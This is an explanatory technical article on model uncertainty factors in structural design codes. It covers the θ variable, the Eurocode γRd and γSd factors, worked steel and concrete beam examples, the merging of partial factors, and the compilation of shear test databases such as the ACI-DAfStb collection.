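# Model uncertainty factors in structural design: allowing for errors in the calculation itself

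## What a structural safety check assumes about its own formulas

Model uncertainty factors are allowances in structural design codes for errors in the calculation itself. An engineer who designs a beam, a column or a bridge deck predicts its resistance (the load or force it can carry before it fails) and the load effect (the force, moment or stress that the loads will produce in it). Both predictions come from a calculation model, which may be a one-line formula or a large computer analysis. Code writers have long allowed for variation in loads and between batches of steel and concrete, but the calculation model adds an error of its own. For example, a formula for the strength of a beam simplifies what happens inside the beam, so a test on a real one rarely gives exactly the calculated strength.

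Modern codes organise the safety check around limit states. BSI's *Eurocode* (2002), the British edition of the European standard EN 1990, defines these as the states beyond which a structure no longer meets its design criteria. Ultimate limit states concern collapse and similar failures, while serviceability limit states concern problems such as deflection and vibration. For an ultimate limit state, the engineer must show that the design load effect does not exceed the design resistance, usually written Ed ≤ Rd.

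### The check on one beam

A steel beam spans 8 m between simple supports. It carries 8 kN per metre each of permanent load (its own weight and the floor's) and imposed load (people and furniture). The largest bending moment, at midspan, is the load per metre times the span squared, divided by eight. For the full 16 kN per metre, this is 128 kN·m. The bending resistance is the steel's yield strength (the stress at which it starts to stretch permanently) times the plastic section modulus, which depends on the size and shape of the cross-section and is 885 cm³ for this beam.

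The engineer puts cautious values into these formulas rather than averages. For a strength, this is the characteristic value, which BSI sets at the level below which 5% of results fall. For wind and snow, it is the load that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year, or about once in 50 years. Where there are too few data for such statistics, the engineer uses a nominal value based on experience. Suppose the steel has a mean yield strength of 262 N/mm² and 5% of results fall below 221 N/mm². The characteristic yield strength is then 221 N/mm², and the characteristic resistance of the beam is about 196 kN·m.

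A partial factor raises a load or lowers a strength to cover one group of uncertainties, giving a design value. Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora (2019), in *Calibrating Partial Factors*, list Eurocode factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for imposed loads, with a Belarusian national value of 1.025 for the yield strength of steel. With these factors, the design load is 22.8 kN per metre and the design load effect is 182 kN·m. The design resistance is 196 divided by 1.025, or 191 kN·m, so the beam passes.

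### Measuring the margin

Passing the check does not tell the engineer how safe the beam is. To judge that, the engineer needs to know how much each quantity varies. The coefficient of variation, V, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (Ellingwood, Galambos, MacGregor and Cornell, National Bureau of Standards, 1980) includes a worked example in which the yield strength has a mean of 262 N/mm² and a V of 0.10, so its standard deviation is 26 N/mm². In the example, the yield strength has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Reliability analysts like this distribution for strengths because it never produces a negative value and because the product of independent lognormal quantities is also lognormal. With this mean and V, 5% of strengths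 fall below 221 N/mm².

The reliability index, β, is the mean margin between resistance and load effect divided by the standard deviation of that margin. If the two are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their variances. When both are normally distributed, β converts directly into a probability of failure, and the usual Eurocode target of 3.8 over 50 years corresponds to about 1 in 14,000. The National Bureau of Standards calls such probabilities "notional". The distributions are seldom known well enough to predict how many real structures will fail, but the probabilities are useful for comparing designs.

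The Bureau's example uses a beam with the same section modulus, 885 cm³, under a fixed moment of 129 kN·m, almost exactly the unfactored moment worked out above. The yield strength varies with V = 0.10 and the section modulus with V = 0.05. The most likely combination of weak steel and small section to cause failure is 167 N/mm² and 772 cm³, whose product is 129 kN·m, and β is 5.14.

The search also yields the sensitivity factors, α, which divide the reliability index among the variables. Here α is 0.868 for the yield strength and 0.497 for the section modulus. Their squares add up to one, so the yield strength accounts for about three quarters of the variance and the section modulus for the rest. For a normally distributed variable, such as the section modulus in this example, the product αβV is the fraction by which it lies below its mean at the point of failure. This is 0.497 × 5.14 ×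 0.05, or about 13%, which reduces the section modulus from 885 to 772 cm³. For the lognormal yield strength, the product is very nearly the fall in the logarithm, and the strength itself drops by about 36%, from 262 to 167 N/mm². For resistance as a whole, the Eurocodes use a fixed α of 0.8.

All of this depends on the unstated assumption that the beam fails at exactly the bending moment given by the formula, yield strength times section modulus.

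### The error that measurement does not remove

The uncertainty in the check comes from the loads, the materials and dimensions, and the calculation model. The loads usually vary most. Nadolski and colleagues collected coefficients of variation of 0.07 to 0.10 for permanent loads and 0.48 to 0.62 for the heaviest snow load of a year. The coefficients for the steel beam's material and dimensions are 0.10 and 0.05, much lower than those for snow.

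An engineer can remove most of the uncertainty in a formula's inputs for one particular beam by testing it in a laboratory. Samples cut from the beam give its actual yield strength, callipers give its dimensions, and a calibrated jack applies a known load. Even then, the predicted strength usually differs from the tested strength. For compact steel beams, the National Bureau of Standards found that tested strength averaged 1.02 times predicted strength, with a coefficient of variation of 0.06. If the ratios follow a bell curve, roughly one beam in three lies more than 6% away from that average. The formula leaves out the strength that steel gains when stretched far beyond yield and the stresses that cooling leaves in a rolled beam. Some of the 0.06 may also come from errors in the jacks and gauges.

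Even a scatter of 6% matters for β. The Bureau's approximate method for lognormal variables gives the beam in the example a β of 5.26 when only the steel and the dimensions vary. Including the formula's error, with a mean of 1.02 and a V of 0.06, lowers β to 4.79. The notional probability of failure rises more than tenfold, even though the formula is slightly conservative on average.

Other formulas are less accurate. In the Bureau's figures for reinforced concrete beams, the coefficient of variation of strength is 0.11 in bending (with the stronger of two grades of reinforcement) and 0.21 in shear for beams without stirrups, the steel links that tie a beam together vertically. Part of this difference comes from the materials, because shear strength depends heavily on the tensile strength of concrete, which varies more than the yield strength of steel. But error in the shear formula probably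 accounts for a good part too, because engineers understand bending much better than shear.

For steel members, error in the resistance formula can add as much uncertainty as variation in the steel. Nadolski and colleagues recommend a coefficient of variation of 0.05 to 0.08 for the resistance itself and 0.05 to 0.10 for the error in calculating it.

### The variable θ

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), which publishes a probabilistic model code for reliability analysis, gives this error a formal definition. In JCSS's *Model Uncertainties*, a calculation model is a function f of basic variables X1 to Xn, the loads and structural properties. Because the function is usually incomplete and inexact, its result differs from the real outcome even when every X is known. The simplest correction is a multiplier:

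real value = θ × f(X1, …, Xn)

Here θ is the model uncertainty, a random variable. If the formula predicts 200 kN·m and the beam carries 204, θ for that beam is 1.02. The mean of θ, μθ, is the bias of the calculation model. For resistance, a bias above 1 means that the formula underestimates strength on average, which is the safe direction. The coefficient of variation of θ, Vθ, measures how much θ varies from one member to the next, relative to its mean. Both come from the ratios of tested to predicted strength over many specimens.

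JCSS also allows an additive form, in which the real value is the prediction plus θ, and a combination of the additive and multiplicative forms. In the additive form, the same beam has a θ of 4 kN·m. The multiplier suits strength formulas better, because a beam ten times as strong could plausibly have the same 2% error but not the same 4 kN·m error. The additive form works better where the prediction is close to zero, as when two loads nearly cancel, because dividing by a very small number can give almost any ratio.

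According to JCSS, the model uncertainty factor θ covers random effects that the calculation model neglects and simplifications in its mathematics. The JCSS list of causes for calculated forces illustrates the neglected effects: three-dimensional behaviour, uneven material, interaction between parts, boundary conditions, connections that are neither fully rigid nor fully free, and imperfections. Effects that differ from one structure to the next mostly show up as scatter, while a simplification that always errs the same way shows up as bias.

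The calculation of the loads themselves, the calculation of the forces they produce and the calculation of resistance each bring an error of this kind. Nadolski and colleagues write the whole check for a steel member as

g = KR R − KE (G + C0 Q)

and the member fails when g is negative. R is the resistance, G the permanent load and Q the part of the variable load that changes with time. KR and KE are θ under other names, one for resistance and one for load effects. C0 carries the error in modelling the variable load, together with factors such as the shape of a roof. They give KR a mean between 1.0 and 1.15, depending on the type of failure, and KE a mean of 1.0 with a coefficient of variation of 0.05.

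A value of the model uncertainty factor θ applies only to one formula and one way of expressing its result. JCSS warns that its statistics change with the exact definition of the output. The National Bureau of Standards ran into this problem with masonry walls, which carry vertical load and bending together. It expressed strength as vertical load, doubted whether that was realistic when the load was far off-centre, and ran a separate calculation for pure bending. JCSS suggests applying θ to the basic variables instead, for example by multiplying the yield strength by it. It calls this theoretically elegant, but it is not the usual practice.

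Whether θ represents natural variation or incomplete knowledge depends on whether the formula is held fixed. The National Bureau of Standards classes modelling error as uncertainty that more information would reduce, unlike inherent scatter. JCSS describes the θ that comes from well-controlled tests as having the nature of an intrinsic uncertainty. These positions are compatible, because further tests of a given formula only establish the scatter more precisely, while a better formula that accounts for something the old one left out can reduce it.

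Often there are no good tests. JCSS says that in many cases the statistics of θ rest purely on engineering judgement, sometimes supported by a comparison between calculation models. A reader therefore cannot tell from a value of 0.05 in a published table whether it summarises hundreds of experiments or the opinion of a committee.

### From a single margin to separate allowances

For much of the twentieth century, structural codes did not include the model uncertainty factor θ. In allowable stress design, the engineer calculated the stress under everyday loads and kept it below a set fraction of the material's strength. The American steel specification allowed 0.66 of the yield strength for compact beams in bending, and the 1951 American concrete code allowed between 0.225 and 0.45 of the concrete's strength. The committees set these fractions by judgment, and each one had to cover heavy loads,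 weak material and inaccurate formulas.

The method was simple, but it gave uneven safety. A heavy concrete roof and a light one, designed for the same snow with the same allowable stresses, do not have the same chance of failure, because engineers can estimate the weight of a roof far better than the weight of snow. The problem is worse when loads oppose each other. In the Bureau's example of a tower wall, dead load produces a compression of 2.8 N/mm² and wind a tension of 3.4. The net tension of 0.7 N/mm² is half of what the material can take, but a 20% increase in wind load would use up the rest. The Bureau links the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this cause.

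Strength design, which followed, put separate factors on loads and resistances. The American concrete code required 0.9 times the resistance to be at least 1.4 times the dead load plus 1.7 times the live load. The committees still chose the numbers largely by judgement. The 1980 study set out to derive load factors from statistics, and to do so its authors had to say where the uncertainty in strength came from. They wrote resistance as the nominal value times three ratios: M for material, F for fabrication (that is, dimensions) and P, for "professional", which is the ratio of tested to predicted strength. For the compact steel beam the figures were:

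| Ratio | Mean | V |
|---|---|---|
| P, test to prediction | 1.02 | 0.06 |
| M, material | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| F, dimensions | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| All combined | 1.07 | 0.13 |

The means multiply, and the squares of the coefficients of variation add. With these numbers, the formula contributes a little over a fifth of the variance in the beam's strength, more than the dimensions do.

The study had no separate ratio for modelling error on the load side, because its coefficients of variation for loads already included an allowance for load modelling and analysis. It calculated β for existing American designs and found typical values of 3.0 for dead load with live or snow load, 2.5 with wind and 1.75 with earthquake. It then proposed load factors that would keep those levels, such as 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load. The committees for steel, concrete and other materials were to choose their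 own resistance factors. Each resistance factor combined P with M and F, so designers who use it do not see P separately.

The 2002 text of the Eurocode EN 1990 lists partial factors for uncertainty in the calculation itself, in addition to those for the materials and loads. γRd covers uncertainty in the resistance calculation, and γSd covers uncertainty in the modelling of loads and their effects. Giving these factors their own symbols did not necessarily make their values more scientific. Nadolski and colleagues note that current European and North American recommendations commonly mix statistical calibration with adjustment to earlier practice.

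BSI's *Eurocode* (2026), the amended second-generation edition of EN 1990, still relies primarily on the partial factor method. BSI will withdraw the first-generation texts on 30 March 2028.

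## Where the codes put the allowance

The Eurocode formulas for the design load effect, Ed, and the design resistance, Rd, each include their own allowance for calculation error. CEN/TC 250, the European committee that writes the Eurocodes, set out second-generation versions of both formulas in a consultation draft of EN 1990 in September 2020.

### The load-effect formula

The draft gives the design load effect as

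Ed = γSd × E{Σ(γf ψ Fk); ad; XRd}

In this expression, Fk is the characteristic value of a load, and γf raises it in case the actual load is worse. ψ is a combination factor, which equals 1 for permanent loads and can reduce variable loads that are unlikely to peak together. Σ means that the loads are combined. ad stands for dimensions and XRd for material properties. Material properties are included because some load effects depend on strength. For example, the pressure of soil on a retaining wall falls as the soil gets stronger. E{…} is the structural analysis that turns these inputs into a bending moment or a force, and γSd multiplies its result.

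γSd is well placed to allow for errors in the calculation. An engineer who knew every load on a steel frame exactly would still calculate the wrong moments if the analysis assumed rigid joints and the real joints gave a little. γf doesn't allow for that error because it applies only to the loads.

The committee's definition of γSd is wider than this, however. The factor covers "the uncertainties of the actions and/or in modelling the effects of actions", where "actions" is the Eurocode word for loads. The "and/or" makes it unclear whether some errors belong to γSd or γf. For example, an engineer estimates the snow on a roof by multiplying the snow on the ground by a shape coefficient, and the error in that coefficient could belong to either factor. Nadolski and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by giving errors in the load model their own factor, γC0.

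### The resistance formula

The design resistance has a similar layout:

Rd = (1/γRd) × R{η Xk/γm; ad; ΣFEd}

Xk is the characteristic strength of a material, and γm covers the chance that the real strength is lower. The conversion factor η turns the strength measured on a test sample into the strength in the structure, allowing for size, moisture, temperature and ageing, and γm also covers the random part of that conversion. The loads FEd appear because they sometimes contribute to resistance, as in friction. R{…} is the resistance formula, such as yield strength times plastic section modulus for a steel beam, and the engineer divides its result by γRd.

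γRd has a second job. Besides the error of the resistance formula, it covers geometric deviations, unless the engineer models them explicitly by adding a deviation to the nominal dimension or subtracting one from it. The draft calls for this when the design is sensitive to a dimension. A reinforcing bar 10 mm out of place costs a slab with an effective depth of 150 mm (the distance from the compressed face to the steel) about 7% of that depth. In a beam with an effective depth of 600 mm, the same mistake costs less than 2%.

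Technicians measure laboratory specimens, so the test-to-prediction ratios contain almost no geometric deviation. A γRd based on those ratios alone is therefore too small to cover everything the committee intended, and the engineer has to allow for geometric deviation separately.

### How the separate factors disappear

Few designers apply γSd or γRd separately, because the draft allows engineers to combine each with another partial factor "for simplicity". On the load side, γf × γSd is called γF when the engineer applies it to the loads and γE when the engineer applies it to the load effect. On the resistance side, γm × γRd is called γM when it divides the material strength and γR when it divides the whole resistance.

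For a structure that responds in proportion to its loads, merging the factors does not change the result. Suppose, for illustration, that γSd is 1.05. For the 8 m steel beam, with its factors of 1.35 and 1.5, γf would then be 1.29 for the permanent load and 1.43 for the imposed load. Multiplying the resulting moment by 1.05 gives 182 kN·m, the same as using 1.35 and 1.5 directly. Similarly, the factor of 1.025 on yield strength could be a γRd of 1.025 and a γm of 1, or any other pair with the same product, and the design resistance would still be 191 kN·m.

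In nonlinear structures, it matters whether the factor is applied to the load or to the load effect. The tension in a taut, initially straight cable grows with roughly the two-thirds power of the load across it, so a factor of 1.5 on the load raises the tension by only 31%. In a slender column, sideways deflection adds to the bending, so the moment grows faster than the load. The draft therefore puts the factor on the loads for linear structures and those that behave like the column, and on the load effect for structures that behave like the cable and carry one predominant load. For both kinds of nonlinear structure, this gives the larger margin.

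The same thing happens with resistance. Suppose a reinforced concrete beam is 300 mm wide, with an effective depth of 500 mm and 1,500 mm² of steel, and the characteristic strengths are 500 N/mm² for the steel and 30 N/mm² for the concrete. Dividing the concrete strength by 1.5 lowers the calculated bending resistance by only about 5%, because the steel governs. Any allowance for formula error inside that 1.5 therefore has almost no effect on this beam, and the separate factor of 1.15 on the steel has to provide the allowance.

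For shear in beams without stirrups, the first-generation Eurocode divides the whole resistance by the concrete factor of 1.5, instead of dividing only the concrete strength. In the formula, which Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang (2022) examine in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, the resistance depends on the cube root of the concrete strength. Dividing the strength by 1.5 would therefore lower the resistance by only 13%, while dividing the whole resistance by 1.5 lowers it by a third. Although the code calls the 1.5 a concrete factor, here it works as a factor on resistance, γR.

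The draft includes a note that γM and γR may have different values although both are γm × γRd, and the same goes for γF and γE. It also leaves the values of γM and γR to the Eurocodes for each material. A designer looks up load factors in an annex of EN 1990 and material factors in the code for concrete or steel, and each factor already includes γSd or γRd.

### From the 2020 draft to the standard

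CEN approved the second-generation EN 1990 on 2 January 2023 and its first amendment on 28 December 2025. The amended version came out in March 2026 as EN 1990-1. It keeps the clauses that held the two formulas in the draft, 8.3.2 for load effects and 8.3.5 for resistance. It also allows a national choice in paragraph 8.3.2.1(4). The draft paragraph with that number covered when to apply the factor to load effects and offered no national choice.

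BSI and the other members of CEN received a draft of the first amendment in March 2024. In chapter 8, it changed only clause 8.3.3.8, on partial factors, which was numbered 8.3.3.7 in the 2020 draft. Because the numbering has shifted, citing clause 8.3.5 is safer than citing "Formula (8.18)", the resistance formula's number in the 2020 draft.

National standards bodies must adopt EN 1990-1 by September 2027 and withdraw conflicting standards by March 2028. NSAI (2026), the Irish standards body, plans to publish all the second-generation Eurocodes together by the end of March 2027, leaving a year when both generations are available. In the United Kingdom, the first-generation texts apply until they are withdrawn, unless an authority or a project specification requires otherwise.

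BSI advises designers to combine first- and second-generation Eurocodes only when they are satisfied that reliability will not fall below the first-generation minimum. One reason for caution is that load and resistance factors can include the allowance for model uncertainty. If the two generations divide that allowance differently, a load factor from one and a resistance factor from the other could cover the same error twice or leave it uncovered.

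The text may change again, because the committee for which BSI acts as secretariat has drafted a second amendment. It would change chapter 8 and the annex on design assisted by testing, and add an annex on design assisted by numerical methods. DIN, BSI's German counterpart, is taking comments on the draft until 21 October 2026.

### Resistance factors and pile factors

American codes also merge the allowance with others, but always put it on the resistance. Their resistance factor φ, usually below 1, multiplies the nominal strength and covers the professional ratio P along with the ratios for material and fabrication. It serves the same purpose as 1/γR.

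The American format varies the factor more finely than the first-generation concrete Eurocode does. The American concrete code uses a φ of 0.90 for ductile bending and 0.75 for shear, equivalent to dividing the calculated strength by 1.11 and 1.33. A code committee can therefore allow for an inaccurate shear formula by lowering φ for shear alone. However, φ is an imperfect guide to a formula's accuracy, since the low value for shear also reflects how little warning shear failures give.

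Merging did less harm to the American factors because the National Bureau of Standards published the data used to derive them in 1980. Anyone with better tests of compact steel beams can replace the figures for P, keep the other two ratios and recalculate the factor.

Foundation engineers sometimes apply the allowance as a separate factor. A pile resists load through friction along its shaft and bearing at its base, and formulas for both can be badly wrong because soil varies and installing the pile disturbs it. The British national annex to the first-generation Eurocode 7, which covers geotechnical design, requires a model factor of 1.4 on pile resistance calculated from soil properties. The factor drops to 1.2 if a maintained load test on the site confirms the calculated ultimate resistance. A pile with a calculated resistance of 2,800 kN counts for 2,000 kN without such a test and about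 2,330 kN with one, before the other partial factors.

Keeping the model factor separate gives the client a reason to pay for a load test, since the factor can be reduced afterwards. Reducing it makes sense because a test on one pile reveals much more about the formula's error at that site than about the natural variation of the ground. A merged factor could also be reduced after a test, but the designer would have to know how much of it allowed for the formula's error.

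Engineers also have to allow for modelling uncertainty explicitly when they use nonlinear finite element analysis under fib Model Code 2020, a guidance document from the international concrete federation. This computer method divides a structure into small pieces and follows them as they crack and yield. *Treatment of modelling uncertainty of NLFEA in fib Model Code 2020* (Engen, Hendriks and colleagues, 2021) deals with this requirement.

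### What the concrete factor of 1.5 covers

The drawback of merging several uncertainties into one factor is easiest to see in γC, the Eurocode partial factor for concrete. Designers across Europe have used its usual value, 1.5, for decades. Slobbe and colleagues report that a review of background documents and consultation with experts gave contradictory explanations of which uncertainties γC covers. They attribute most of the current partial factors for concrete structures to expert judgement and to matching earlier design procedures. Sound background documents are missing, and the original reports are hard to obtain.

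This uncertainty matters in practice because the same factor of 1.5 appears in most concrete formulas, whatever their quality. The bending formula rests on a well-established physical theory, but the first-generation formula for shear in members without stirrups is a curve fitted to tests. A single factor cannot give both formulas the same reliability, so the code committees adjusted the fitted coefficients in the weaker formulas, including the one in the shear formula, for which the code recommends 0.18.

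Slobbe and colleagues compared the shear formula with 744 tests and found that the tested strength averaged 1.14 times the prediction. A coefficient of about 0.20 would match the average test, so the formula's coefficient of 0.18 already includes part of the allowance for formula error. The rest is in the partial factor of 1.5. Few users know about the margin in the coefficient, and a designer who reads only the code cannot tell how much of the allowance is in each number.

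Slobbe and colleagues accept that such a formula may still lead to safe designs, although their own recalibration suggests that the margin in shear is too small. They warn that users who do not know its history may apply it wrongly and make unsafe decisions. Two mistakes seem particularly easy to make:

- A researcher refits the coefficient to a new set of tests, gets 0.20 and keeps the factor of 1.5. The design resistance rises by about 11% and most of the hidden margin is gone, although the new formula looks like an improvement.
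- A precast factory controls its concrete strictly and uses that to justify lowering γC from 1.5 to 1.4. The design shear resistance rises by 7%. But stricter control does nothing for the accuracy of the shear formula, which is the main source of uncertainty, and the concrete strength enters only through a cube root.

The load side may have a similar gap. Xhemsi Malja's doctoral thesis at EPFL in Lausanne addresses a common inconsistency in concrete design. Engineers often calculate the internal forces while neglecting the reinforcing steel, then check the cross-sections as if the concrete were cracked and the steel could yield. The load factors should cover the resulting error, but reliability analysts often neglect it when they calibrate those factors. Merging the allowance into the load factor makes this easier to overlook, since a γF of 1.35 looks the same whether or not it includes an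 allowance for errors in the analysis.

### The case for merging

Merging has real advantages for everyday design. Nadolski and colleagues write the factors for a steel member as

γM = γRd γm, γG = γSd γg and γQ = γSd γC0 γq

where γG and γQ are the factors for permanent and variable loads. A designer who kept everything separate would need six factors for one beam instead of three, and would apply them again for each load combination and each member. Every additional factor is another number to look up, forget or apply twice. Slobbe and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off: fewer factors are more convenient, while more factors allow economical design over a wider range of structures.

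A combined factor is also easier to calibrate, because in a linear check the reliability of the beam depends only on the product of the factors. A committee can adjust γM until typical designs reach the target β without deciding how much of it covers the steel and how much covers the formula. Separating the two would require data on each, and good test data on the formula are often lacking.

These arguments are strong for a designer who applies the code as written, but much weaker for someone who wants to change part of it, such as a researcher with a better formula, a factory with better quality control or an engineer assessing an old bridge with measured dimensions. These users need to know the components of each merged factor. A code could reasonably print the merged factors in its main text and publish the components separately, as the second-generation concrete Eurocode nearly does.

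### Annex A of the 2023 concrete Eurocode

The 2023 concrete Eurocode, EN 1992-1-1, still gives designers ready-made factors. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete* (Feiri, Lux and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard values for normal use as 1.15 for reinforcing steel and 1.5 for concrete, based on particular classes of workmanship and dimensional tolerance. For shear and punching (a column breaking through a slab) in members without shear reinforcement, a new factor, γV, of 1.4 replaces γC. The factor for shear therefore no longer has the same name and value as the factor for concrete strength, which removes one source of confusion.

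Annex A of the code shows how to recalculate these factors when the uncertainty is smaller than the standard values assume. The 2004 edition already allowed reductions for strict quality control, measured dimensions and strength tests on existing structures. The new annex applies to a wider range of conditions, including new and existing members cast on site and precast members, and its formula has an explicit term for model uncertainty:

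γM = exp(αR β VRM)/μRM

Here μRM is the combined bias of the resistance (the average real resistance relative to the value calculated from characteristic and nominal inputs), and VRM is its combined coefficient of variation. The annex uses 0.8 for αR and 3.8 for β. For shear, the combined coefficient of variation comes from five sources, whose squares add:

| Source of uncertainty in γV | V as it enters the sum | Share of variance |
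|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength in test cylinders | 0.033 | 6% |
| Difference between cylinders and structure | 0.040 | 9% |
| Effective depth of 200 mm | 0.050 | 13% |
| Error of the shear formula | 0.107 | 61% |
| Remaining variables | 0.046 | 11% |

The cube root reduces both concrete terms to a third of their original size. The total is 0.137, and with a combined bias of 1.085 the formula gives a γV of 1.40.

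The table shows that γV is, in first-generation terms, mostly a γRd. If the cylinder strengths did not vary at all and the bias stayed the same, γV would fall only from 1.40 to 1.38. If a better formula reduced the formula's scatter from 0.107 to 0.06, γV would fall to 1.27. For deeper members, the annex reduces both the scatter and the bias of the effective depth, because a bar 10 mm out of place matters less. With an effective depth of 500 mm instead of 200 mm, γV works out at 1.34.

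The new annex does not specify the probability distributions of the variables. Feiri and colleagues also point out that its formula simplifies the Eurocode procedure for deriving resistance from tests, and that this gives slightly higher reliability indices. For the shear case, restoring the omitted term would raise γV by about 1%. The method is meant for a combined coefficient of variation below 0.20. The first-generation shear formula would exceed that limit through its error alone, since Slobbe and colleagues found a scatter of 0.24 in its test-to-prediction ratios.

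## Collecting tests and computing the ratios

The value of 0.107 that Annex A uses for the error of the shear formula is only as reliable as the tests it comes from. Dividing tested by predicted strength is easy, and most mistakes happen earlier, when an analyst decides which tests to include and which numbers to put into the formula.

### Fixing the formula and the failure

The analyst starts by choosing one calculation model and one type of failure, because the ratios apply only to that combination. Krejsa, Holický and Sýkora (2014), in *Uncertainty in Shear Resistance of Reinforced Concrete Beams with Stirrups*, checked the same 199 beams against each of the three levels of shear formula in fib Model Code 2010. The mean ratio was 2.23 for the simplest formula, 1.88 for the intermediate one and 1.11 for the most detailed.

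Formulas for the same failure can also be designed to predict different levels of strength. Nadolski and Sykora (2014), in *Uncertainty in Resistance Models for Steel Members*, point out that the Eurocode buckling curves for steel members follow the strength that 5% of results fall below, while the American and Canadian curves follow the mean. They give this as the main reason published ratios differ so much for beams that buckle sideways. The American formula has a mean ratio of 0.99 for rolled beams under uniform moment. The Eurocode formulas have means of 1.11 to 1.29 for rolled beams, but part of the excess over 1 is deliberate margin.

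The analyst also needs a definition of failure, which may be the maximum load, a limiting strain or a limiting deflection. The choice matters for compact steel beams, which keep gaining strength as they bend. In one series of 32 beams that Nadolski and Sykora describe, the researchers took the strength as the lower of the maximum load and the load at which the beam had rotated by 6° at its support. A limit of 8° would have given a higher strength for any beam still gaining strength at 6°. Nadolski and Sykora use the maximum load and expect more scatter with the other definitions. Pooling tests that use different definitions adds scatter unrelated to the formula.

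Shear in concrete beams without stirrups shows why the type of failure must be defined precisely. The way a beam fails depends largely on the shear span (the distance from the support to the load) divided by the effective depth. In a slender beam, where this ratio is above about 2.5, a diagonal crack runs through the whole section and the beam fails. In a shorter beam, the load can still reach the support through the compressed concrete after the crack forms, so the beam carries more. Hardy, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforced Concrete Shear Wall Capacity Advances*, stress that there is no clean boundary between slender and short beams. An American committee set the limit at 2.5, and the largest shear collection described below uses 2.4. If short beams are included in the data for a slender-beam formula, they raise the mean ratio of measured to calculated strength and make the formula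 look safer for slender beams than it is.

### Planning new tests and using old ones

An engineer who commissions new tests can prevent many of these problems. Annex D of *prEN 1990:2020* (2020), the consultation draft discussed above, covers design assisted by testing and sets out what to settle beforehand. The engineer and the laboratory agree a plan that covers the aims, the possible types of failure, the specimens, the loading, the measurements and the method of evaluation. In it they also specify which parameters will vary and over what range the results should be valid. If more than one type of failure might govern, pilot tests come first to identify the critical one. The specimens should represent the real structure and form a statistically representative sample.

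The most important requirement for the ratios is that technicians measure every basic variable in the formula on every specimen. The draft's requirement for publication is weaker, because it calls for enough data for an independent assessment only "where agreed with relevant parties". A later researcher may therefore find the failure load in a report but not the steel strength.

Most ratios come from old tests that laboratories carried out for their own purposes, and the records often have gaps. Sýkora, Holický and Krejsa (2013), in *Model Uncertainty for Shear Resistance of Reinforced Concrete Beams with Shear Reinforcement*, used a collection of 222 beams with stirrups from the University of Stellenbosch. They dropped 22 because the amount and strength of the stirrups were missing. Krejsa and colleagues, who used the same collection, also lacked the stirrup spacing for 67 tests. None of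 their formulas needed the spacing, so they left these tests out only when checking whether spacing affected the ratio. Leaving tests out only where the missing value is needed is sensible. Filling the gap with a typical value would keep more tests, but any error in that value would be counted as error in the formula.

### The ACI-DAfStb shear collection

Engineers have done this work most systematically for shear in concrete beams, where design rules depend heavily on tests. Reineck, Kuchma and colleagues (2003), in *Shear Database for Reinforced Concrete Members without Shear Reinforcement*, noted that thousands of such tests existed but that code provisions usually rested on a limited and somewhat arbitrary subset. A committee that picks its own tests can easily, if unintentionally, favour those that suit its formula.

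*ACI-DAfStb databases 2015 with shear tests for evaluating relationships* (Dunkelberg and Reineck, 2017) describes how the collection grew. Karl-Heinz Reineck began it in 1997, and three other groups checked it. Daniel Kuchma was building his own collection at the same time, and the two published a first joint version in 2003. Since 2010, a joint group of the American Concrete Institute (ACI) and the German Committee for Structural Concrete (DAfStb) has continued the work. Several national and international working groups discussed and largely agreed on the selection rules and the factors for converting strength values, so the rules do not depend on the preferences of anyone proposing a new formula.

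A test is used to check formulas only if it meets requirements such as a minimum concrete strength and a minimum height and width, and passes a check that the beam did not fail in bending. These rules exclude many of the tests. Reineck and Todisco (2014) kept 222 of 338 tests on short beams in *Database of Shear Tests for Non-slender Reinforced Concrete Beams without Stirrups*. Dunkelberg reports in *The 2015 ACI-DAfStb Database of Shear Tests on Slender Prestressed Concrete Beams* that 214 of 574 tests on slender prestressed beams without stirrups remained.

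The main set, of slender reinforced beams without stirrups, has grown from one edition to the next:

| Edition | Point loads | Distributed loads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 744 | 40 | 784 |
| 2020 | 892 | 54 | 946 |

The 2015 edition has as many point-load tests as Slobbe and colleagues used to check the first-generation shear formula. DAfStb published the 2020 edition in 2022.

Users often filter the collection again. *Analysis of shear strength of complementary mechanisms trends in reinforced concrete beams* compares American and Brazilian formulas, starting from 1,356 tests. It excludes short beams, beams under distributed loads and beams with concrete strengths outside 20 to 100 N/mm², which leaves 617 beams from 88 studies. Most of these beams are in the lowest ranges of concrete strength, slenderness and depth, since larger and stronger specimens are harder to make and test.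 A mean ratio from this set therefore mostly describes small beams of ordinary concrete.

The 617 beams also come in clusters, averaging seven per study, and beams from one laboratory often share a concrete mix, a loading rig and a team of technicians. If the rig reads 3% high, every ratio from that study is 3% too high. If 30% of the variance in the ratios were common to all the beams in a study, the 617 beams would determine the mean ratio only about as precisely as 220 independent tests. Published studies may also agree partly because they used some of the same beams.

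Groups of nearly identical beams also show how much strength varies when the formula predicts the same value each time. In *Scatter in the shear capacity of slender RC members without web reinforcement*, Sangiorgio, Silfwerbrand and Mancini combined 13 groups of comparable tests from the ACI-DAfStb collection with simulated data. Their results suggest that the concrete's tensile strength and shrinkage deserve closer study, and that dimensions and compressive strength matter less. Shear formulas normally use compressive strength, but measuring it more carefully would probably not reduce this scatter much.

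### Removing tests that failed in another way

A shear test in which the beam fails in bending does not measure shear strength. Suppose the concrete beam from the previous section, 300 mm wide with an effective depth of 500 mm, has measured strengths of 38 N/mm² for the concrete and 550 N/mm² for the steel, and is loaded 1.5 m from the support. With 1,500 mm² of steel, the first-generation Eurocode formula predicts a shear failure at 148 kN, while a bending failure would need about 255 kN, so shear clearly governs. With 600 mm² of steel, the predictions are 109 kN for shear and 107 kN for bending, so the beam could fail either way.

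If a lightly reinforced beam fails in bending at 112 kN, the test shows only that its shear strength was at least 112 kN. An analyst who counts it as a shear failure gets a test-to-prediction ratio of 1.03, which looks like a good prediction. Counting bending failures as shear failures gives ratios that are too low and can make a conservative formula look merely accurate.

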